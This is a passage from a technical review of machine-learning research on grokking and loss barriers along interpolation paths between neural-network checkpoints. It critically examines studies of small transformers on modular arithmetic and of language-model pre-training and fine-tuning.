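The special split may thus prevent grokking only because it gives the network too few distinct facts. Varma and colleagues had already argued that generalisation needs a critical amount of data, and their argument doesn't depend on the shape of low-loss regions.

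In Tian and colleagues' scheme, no choice of optimiser settings can produce grokking if the data are insufficient for the task. But they tested the special split without weight decay. With strong weight decay, Nanda and colleagues' network grokked at a coverage of only about 51 per cent. The two studies also differ in architecture and modulus, which could also explain the different results, but the comparison suggests that weight decay affects how much data is enough. The obvious next test is to train on the special split with weight decay.

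### Escape from a trap, or slow movement

Some accounts of grokking hold that the network is trapped during the plateau. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained transformers on six arithmetic operations modulo 97, and the models grokked four of them. One direction in weight space accounted for 68 to 83 per cent of the variation in the attention weights during training. Xu proposes that the network is confined to a small set of directions while curvature builds up around it, until it escapes to the generalising solution.

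The evidence for a barrier is a quantity called the commutator defect. Starting from the same weights, one takes a gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B, and repeats this in the opposite order. If θ_AB and θ_BA are the results, g_A and g_B the gradients and η the step size, the defect is

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖).

In all 12 grokking runs of the main experiment, D began to rise sharply 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90 per cent. It is a useful early warning, but it doesn't measure the height of a barrier. For small steps,

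D ≈ ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / (‖g_A‖ · ‖g_B‖),

where H_A and H_B describe the curvature of the loss on each batch. A bowl-shaped loss with no barrier anywhere can have a large defect if the two batches have different minima. The numerator is also proportional to the size of the gradients and the denominator to its square. If both gradients shrink tenfold while the curvature stays the same, D rises tenfold. Some of the rise on the plateau could therefore come from shrinking gradients.

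Xu also weakened the part of the gradient outside the network's main directions during training. Weakening it by 75 per cent delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, and removing it prevented grokking. Using random directions in place of the main ones had little effect at intermediate strengths, but this is a weak control. Sixteen random directions out of about 290,000 contain almost none of the gradient, so weakening the rest shrinks the whole gradient by nearly the same factor, and the AdamW optimiser largely cancels such a change of scale. Pushing the weights in the directions that make up the defect did not speed up grokking in any of 27 runs. In Xu's *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), similar interventions sped up grokking by about 32 per cent when the task was translating commands into actions and 50 per cent when it was tracking nested brackets. These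 experiments show that some directions matter for grokking, but not whether the loss rises as the network leaves the memorising solution.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* does give barrier heights, for a small model with 170 dimensions. The lowest-loss route out of the trapped state has the barrier of 0.003 mentioned earlier. The study also inferred an effective barrier from how long the network took to escape at different learning rates, which change the strength of the noise. This barrier was 0.15 ± 0.05, some fifty times as high, and the study attributes the difference to curvature and to the many dimensions of the space. Evidently, a network whose best route out has a barrier of 0.003 can stay trapped for much longer than that height suggests. But noise-driven escape can't explain grokking in general, because Lin and Wang's networks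 grokked without sampling noise.

Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*. They rely on a 2025 study by some of the same researchers, which estimated the number of weight settings at each combination of training loss and test accuracy. Generalising settings were far more numerous than memorising ones, and the number did not drop sharply at the accuracies in between. The training loss fell steadily during the transition. They conclude that a network stays on the plateau because its progress is slow, not because a bottleneck or ridge blocks it.

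Chan and colleagues observed this slowness in their own experiments. They trained a one-layer transformer to compute x² + y modulo 67 and measured how far its weights moved in 20 epochs. The distance fell from about 1 to about 0.01 within the first 100 epochs, and to about 0.0001 by the end of training. The path also became almost straight. When they branched copies at epoch 100 or 1,000 and disturbed them with weak noise, the copies stayed nearly identical for a long time, much like Lin and Wang's late siblings. They compare this state to glass, in which molecules move too slowly for the material to settle into its most stable arrangement.

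Physicists speed up simulations of glass by swapping particles, so the researchers tried swapping weights. Whenever a layer's path became nearly straight, they swapped randomly chosen pairs of its weights, one pair for every hundred weights. They undid the swaps if the training loss rose above its value at the start of training. With swapping and no weight decay, networks generalised after about 650 epochs, compared with about 3,000 for ordinary training with weight decay. Adding strong random noise to the weights had a similar effect.

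Neither finding rules out a barrier. A count of parameter settings doesn't show how they are connected. The limit on swaps was also so loose that an exchange could move a network across almost any barrier. Swapping would be expected to speed up generalisation whether the network was trapped or only slow. The steady fall in training loss is stronger evidence against a barrier, because it comes from the path the network took.

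*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes mathematically how slow movement could produce the delay. It analyses training in very small steps with weight decay of strength λ:

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw,

where w stands for the weights and F for the training loss. At first the gradient of F dominates, and the weights settle on a connected set of points where that gradient is zero. Only weight decay then still moves them. After a time of about 1/λ they begin to drift along this set towards smaller weights, and the network may come to generalise on the way. Halving λ doubles the wait. There is no ridge on this route.

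Lin and Wang see their results as consistent with this picture, because the timing of generalisation changes smoothly with weight decay and the solutions stay linearly connected. The parity task fits less well, because the overall size of the weights stayed within about 4 per cent of its starting value during the plateau, when the drift should have reduced it. Lin and Wang suggest that the updates from the loss roughly balanced weight decay until shortly before generalisation. A trap could also make the timing change smoothly if weight decay gradually lowered its rim, so the effects on timing don't distinguish a trap from drift.

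### Blending two runs before they generalise

Truong (2026), in *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, found an abrupt switch along an interpolation path, but what switched was not the loss. The study trained one-layer transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 59 and took checkpoints from pairs of independent runs, A and B, before either had grokked. It separated the weights of each checkpoint into a length r and a direction u, so that θ = r · u, and then blended only the directions:

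u(t) = [sin((1 − t)φ) · u_A + sin(tφ) · u_B] / sin φ,

where φ is the angle between u_A and u_B. This moves along an arc instead of a straight line. A straight-line average of two perpendicular directions would be about 29 per cent shorter than either, which would change the length as well.

Truong scaled each blend to the length of A's weights and trained it until it generalised. Truong then compared the frequencies in the resulting network's representation of the numbers, which are the kind Nanda and colleagues found in their circuit, with those in the finished versions of A and B. When training started from A's or B's direction, the final circuit resembled that network's. When it started from a random direction at the same angle from A, the final circuit resembled neither.

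The blends switched abruptly from an A-like to a B-like circuit. On average, 82 to 88 per cent of the change fell within a single step of 0.25 in t, whereas a steady change would have put 25 per cent in each step. On a finer grid, a few representative pairs showed the same jump between two plateaus.

This jump marks a boundary between starting points that lead to different circuits. The loss need not be higher at the boundary, because two nearby starting points with no barrier between them can still diverge later in training. Truong did not measure the loss of the blends before training them further. Both outcomes are generalising circuits, so the boundary doesn't separate memorising from generalising solutions.

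The experiment does show that while a network is still on the plateau, its weights already influence which general circuit it will form. The strength of this influence depends on the length of A's weights. Runs with long weights, which were far from grokking, switched to B's circuit at t between 0.24 and 0.30, while runs with shorter weights, which were close to grokking, switched only between 0.64 and 0.89. This matches Lin and Wang's finding that later pulses are less able to redirect a run. However, Truong chose pairs with very different lengths, so the experiment doesn't show how the threshold varies in between.

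Truong trained 32 seeds on each task, and no two on the same task ended with nearly the same frequencies, so a task can have many general circuits. Lin and Wang's early siblings, which had barriers between them, may therefore have used the same algorithm with different frequencies in the addition task. If so, they would have different circuits but rely on the same input features, and whether such a barrier indicates a new mechanism would depend on how "mechanism" is defined. Lin and Wang did not compare the siblings' circuits, and they measured each network when it first reached 95 per cent test accuracy, which may be too early for such a comparison. In Truong's runs, the frequencies kept changing after generalisation and took a median of 1,250 to 1,850 further steps to complete 90 per cent of that change.

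## Barriers between checkpoints of language models

The barrier test is harder to apply to a language model than to a small network that groks modular addition, which has only one rule to learn. A language model learns grammar, facts, arithmetic and much else at different times, while its average loss usually falls smoothly. A barrier between two of its checkpoints could come from any of these changes, and a change in one skill might not produce a visible barrier.

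Researchers know roughly when some abilities appear. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained nine new runs of the Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. At every size and with nearly every seed, accuracy began to rise above chance around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Other researchers had seen induction heads form at about the same point. These are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. If barriers mark new mechanisms, there should be a barrier around that step.

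### Consecutive checkpoints in pre-training

The most direct measurements come from Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*. They compared ordinary pre-training with five low-rank methods, which save memory by restricting the weights or their updates to fewer dimensions. They trained models with 60, 130 and 350 million weights on web text, for about 10,000, 20,000 and 60,000 steps respectively. They measured the validation loss along the straight line between the weights of consecutive checkpoints, such as those from steps 1,000 and 2,000.

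For every method, the barriers shrank as training went on. Shivagunde and colleagues published the heights as a heatmap and described a steady decline, with no peak in the middle of training. They did not compare the barriers with the onset of any particular ability.

The decline itself may come from the formula. They used the plain-mean score, which comes to half the drop in loss between two checkpoints even if the loss never rises on the line between them. The effect can be large. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), researchers measured the loss of Pythia 160M on a fixed sample of text at five checkpoints:

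| Steps | Loss at the two checkpoints | Plain-mean score if the loss never rises |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 3.734 and 3.140 | 0.297 |
| 2,000 to 3,000 | 3.140 and 2.964 | 0.088 |
| 3,000 to 5,000 | 2.964 and 2.801 | 0.082 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 2.801 and 2.677 | 0.062 |

The score drops by more than two thirds between the first two rows, even though there is no barrier in the ordinary sense. The weighted score that Lin and Wang used would largely avoid this problem.

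Two of the low-rank methods, CoLA and ReLoRA, had higher barriers between consecutive checkpoints than the others. ReLoRA's loss also rose 10 to 100 times as steeply as the other methods' when the researchers moved its weights in random directions. Even a modest step can produce a barrier where the loss curves this sharply, so ReLoRA's higher barriers don't necessarily mean that it acquired more new mechanisms.

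The barriers also correlated with performance on 11 language tasks (−0.69, −0.70 and −0.55 for the three model sizes). Each correlation covers 30 checkpoints, five from each method. Barriers fall and task scores rise during training, so the two would correlate negatively even if neither affected the other.

Reports on much larger models suggest that neighbouring checkpoints late in training have little or no barrier between them. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model trained on 25 trillion tokens. While the learning rate was constant, averaging the weights of recent checkpoints gave better benchmark results than the individual checkpoints did. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) found that such averages could match a model whose learning rate had been lowered in the usual way. These averages would do badly if high barriers separated the checkpoints. The models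 were still learning at the time, but neither report tests for a change in a specific skill between the averaged checkpoints.

Checkpoints much further apart can have a large barrier between them. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. In four models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, the loss fell steadily along the line from the instruction-tuned version to the base, so there was no barrier, even though this tuning greatly changes how a model responds. For two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B with further pre-training, one on code and one on mathematics, the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 along the line to the base model. These two versions may have acquired new mechanisms, but further pre-training can also move the weights a long way, which could produce a barrier by itself.

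### Models trained by different methods

Shivagunde and colleagues also measured barriers between methods at the same training step. They left out CoLA, whose layers they could not convert to the common format. Barriers between the remaining methods were about 2 to 8 and grew during training. The researchers conclude that each method ends in its own basin.

They trained only one model per method at each size, so they had no pair of runs that differed only in the seed. Barriers between such runs are about as high as those between methods. Li and Shen measured barriers of 4.6 to 9.9 between separately trained Pythia models, and aligning the models removed most of the barrier. Without a seed baseline or alignment, a barrier of 2 to 8 is not evidence that two methods produce different mechanisms.

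The growth too may have a simple explanation, which is that the two models improve while their blend does not. Suppose the blend guesses evenly among 32,000 tokens throughout training, which gives a loss of about 10.4. The barrier is then about 5.4 when both models have a loss of 5, and about 7.4 when both have improved to 3.

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* reports the opposite result for two fine-tuning methods. Evolution strategies add random noise to a model's weights many times, score each noisy copy on a task, and move the weights towards the noise that scored well. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several answers to each question and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely. The researchers applied both to Qwen3-4B on four tasks in turn: arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension.

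The two methods reached similar accuracy, but evolution strategies moved the weights much farther. After the first task, evolution strategies had moved them 87.28 units from the starting model and GRPO had moved them 1.00. After the fourth, the distances were 173.00 and 1.84. Yet accuracy changed smoothly on the line between the two models, and models along that line often did at least as well as either endpoint.

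*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* explains this by a random walk. Most directions in weight space hardly affect the task, so evolution strategies accumulate noise in them. For d weights, T steps, step size α and N noisy copies per step, the expected distance is

distance ≈ √(α² · T · d / N).

With α = 0.00075, N = 30 and d = 4 billion, this gives about 87 for T = 100 and about 173 for T = 400, and both match the measured distances. Two models can therefore be very far apart and still be connected if most of the distance lies in directions that don't matter.

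If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes made by the two methods, the midpoint of the line is

starting model + ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂.

Good accuracy at the midpoint means that half of one method's change works alongside half of the other's. This could happen if both methods strengthened one mechanism that the starting model already had, or if they strengthened two mechanisms that can operate side by side, like the parallel circuits in grokking.

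The study describes the path as free of a loss barrier, but it measured only task accuracy at the five points, which makes the result weaker still. Loss can rise while accuracy stays the same. For example, if the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the loss on that answer rises from 0.05 to 0.60, but a model that picks its most likely answer is still right.

The models did differ on tests of other abilities. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy went from 77.5 per cent to 73.8 with evolution strategies and to 78.3 with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, it went from 79.7 per cent to 81.9 with evolution strategies and to 78.4 with GRPO. But random drift could damage stored knowledge without changing how a model solves the four tasks. To find out whether the mechanisms differ, researchers would have to examine the models' circuits or change features of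 the task questions.

Much of the contrast is probably because both models started from the same pre-trained weights, whereas the low-rank comparison began with pre-training itself. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) trained RoBERTa from scratch and fine-tuned two copies of each of several checkpoints. For checkpoints from after step 6,250, performance no longer dropped on the line between the copies. However, Juneja and colleagues found with BERT that a shared start does not guarantee a connection. Kwok and colleagues found in tests on MultiBERT and OLMo checkpoints that longer pre-training can also raise barriers.

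### Changes that an average loss hides

Suppose that a model acquires a new mechanism for a skill that matters for one token in 200. If the loss on those tokens rises by 2 halfway between the old and new checkpoints, and the other tokens are unaffected, the average loss rises by only 0.01. Rises and falls can also cancel. The excess loss at each point on the line is an average over examples, so

barrier in the average loss ≤ average of the barriers for individual examples.

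The two sides are equal only if the examples can all reach their peaks at the same point on the line.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to find changes that the average hides. It splits the change in loss between neighbouring checkpoints by example and by direction in weight space:

1. At intervals during training, find the directions in which the average loss curves most, keeping each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones.
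2. For each example x and direction b, estimate how much of the change in loss came from movement along b.
3. Add up these amounts over training, which gives one curve per example and direction.
4. For each direction, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

If m is the distance moved along b between two checkpoints, the estimate in step 2 is

change in loss on x ≈ (slope along b) · m + ½ · (curvature along b) · m².

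The slope comes from the loss on x alone. Calculating the curvature separately for every example would take too much compute, so the researchers approximate the curvature for x from the curvature of the average loss.

One test of POLCA used a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves mostly separated them by position, and digits that required a carry made up at most 51 per cent of any group. With POLCA, they made up 97 per cent of one group. About 36 per cent of the POLCA groups also had a sudden change after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did.

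In a 40-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, the groups corresponded to grammatical patterns. One contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "my brother, a doctor", and another contained similar-looking phrases such as items in a list. Along one direction, the loss rose for one of these two groups and fell for the other, so the changes would partly cancel in an average.

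The figure of 97 per cent describes only the best group. Before grouping, the researchers also discarded examples whose loss rose along the direction being studied, on average 2,361 of the 5,000 digits. A sudden change along one direction does not prove that a new circuit has formed. Kangaslahti and colleagues concede that one direction may mix several concepts, and that the method needs frequent checkpoints and computationally intensive curvature calculations that are hard to scale up.

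POLCA follows the steps that training took, so it doesn't measure barriers. But researchers could apply the same idea to the straight line between two checkpoints with little extra computation, because computing an average loss already requires the loss on every token. They could group tokens by skill and calculate a weighted score for each group. With hundreds of groups, some would show a barrier by chance, so researchers should confirm any barrier on new examples of the same skill.

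### Checkpoints at unequal distances

A peak in the barriers could also occur only because the weights moved further between those two checkpoints. In Singh and colleagues' approximation, a barrier grows with the square of the distance between checkpoints if the curvature stays the same.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) describes two changes in BERT during pre-training. First, some attention heads abruptly began to link words by grammatical relation, for example a verb to its object. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Known transitions are rarely visible in the average loss, but it fell steeply during both of these changes.

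The researchers asked whether the model had reorganised itself or the optimiser had just taken longer steps for a while. They plotted the same measurements against three alternatives to the step count:

- the overall size of the weights, ‖wₜ‖
- the distance from the random starting weights, ‖wₜ − w₀‖
- the length of the path travelled, which is the sum of the distances between successive checkpoints.

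The changes remained abrupt on every scale in all three runs. The path length is an underestimate because the weights may not move in a straight line between two saved checkpoints.

A barrier study also needs to control for the straight-line distance between checkpoints, either by choosing pairs the same distance apart or by comparing each barrier with those of other pairs at that distance. Plotting barriers against distance travelled would show whether a peak falls where the weights moved quickly, but it would not change the peak's height. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), which tests the effect of a single training example, uses a related control, comparing both the barrier and the distance between two matched runs with the values for 28 pairs of runs that differ in seed.

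In Pythia, this control matters most when the known abilities appear. The published checkpoints are from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps from step 1,000. The learning rate reaches its maximum at about step 2,000. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the models' internal representations changed most from one checkpoint to the next between about steps 1,000 and 10,000, roughly in line with the learning rate. A peak in the barriers around step 1,000 or 2,000 would therefore be likely whether or not induction heads cause one.

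Other published checkpoints are too far apart to help. In the MultiBERT runs, both grammatical changes that Chen and colleagues studied were over by about step 20,000, before the first intermediate checkpoint.

An intervention would be a stronger control than distance alone. Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the loss to discourage attention between grammatically related words. The abrupt changes disappeared, and after 100,000 steps the model with the penalty was right on 67 per cent of the grammar tests, compared with 74 per cent without it. If the barriers peaked at this transition in ordinary runs but not in penalised runs, with checkpoints the same distance apart, the peak would probably be connected with the new attention pattern. The comparison would not be conclusive, because the penalty could affect other parts of the network too.

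### Worsening during training

Some models get temporarily worse at a task during training before they get better. This worsening and a loss barrier on the straight line between two checkpoints can each occur without the other, because the barrier is measured on blended networks that training never visited.

The loss can rise and fall during training without there being a barrier between the checkpoints before and after. For example, in a straight valley where the loss is 5x² and x is the distance from the floor, an oversized step might move the network from the floor to x = 0.5, where the loss is 1.25. If the network then returns to the floor further along, the loss is zero everywhere on the line between its weights before the step and after the return. A barrier can also exist when the loss never rose during training, as it did between the first and last checkpoints of the two-unit network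 that drifted along a curve of constant loss.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, interpret a temporary worsening in a model's output as the crossing of a barrier. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, using five seeds. Between about epochs 230 and 250, the average length of the correct words it wrote began to rise sharply, from about 1.5 characters towards 2.5. The number of different incorrect words peaked at about the same time, then collapsed. They compare the model to a physical system that has to become more disordered before it can settle into a new state.

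They found that training and validation loss were smooth throughout the change, which is evidence against this reading. They did not measure the loss between checkpoints. The variety of wrong words is also a poor measure of how badly a model performs. There are only 26 one-letter strings but 17,576 three-letter ones, so a model that starts to write longer words can produce many more different wrong words, even if it predicts each character better than before. The model also generally wrote the most likely character at each point, so a small, gradual change in its probabilities could abruptly change the text.

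Larger models provide clearer examples of a model getting worse at a task without its average loss rising. *Copying Before Suppression* tested Pythia 160M on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model has to give "Mary" a higher probability than "John". The model's accuracy fell below chance early in training and then recovered, while its average loss fell at every checkpoint in the table above. In BERT, Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on a few kinds of grammar test dropped when the new attention pattern appeared, just as the average loss was falling steeply.

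A rise in loss does not always lead to a better mechanism. Two of the ten 410-million-parameter Pythia runs had sudden loss spikes, and van der Wal and colleagues found that both ended with unusually low accuracy.
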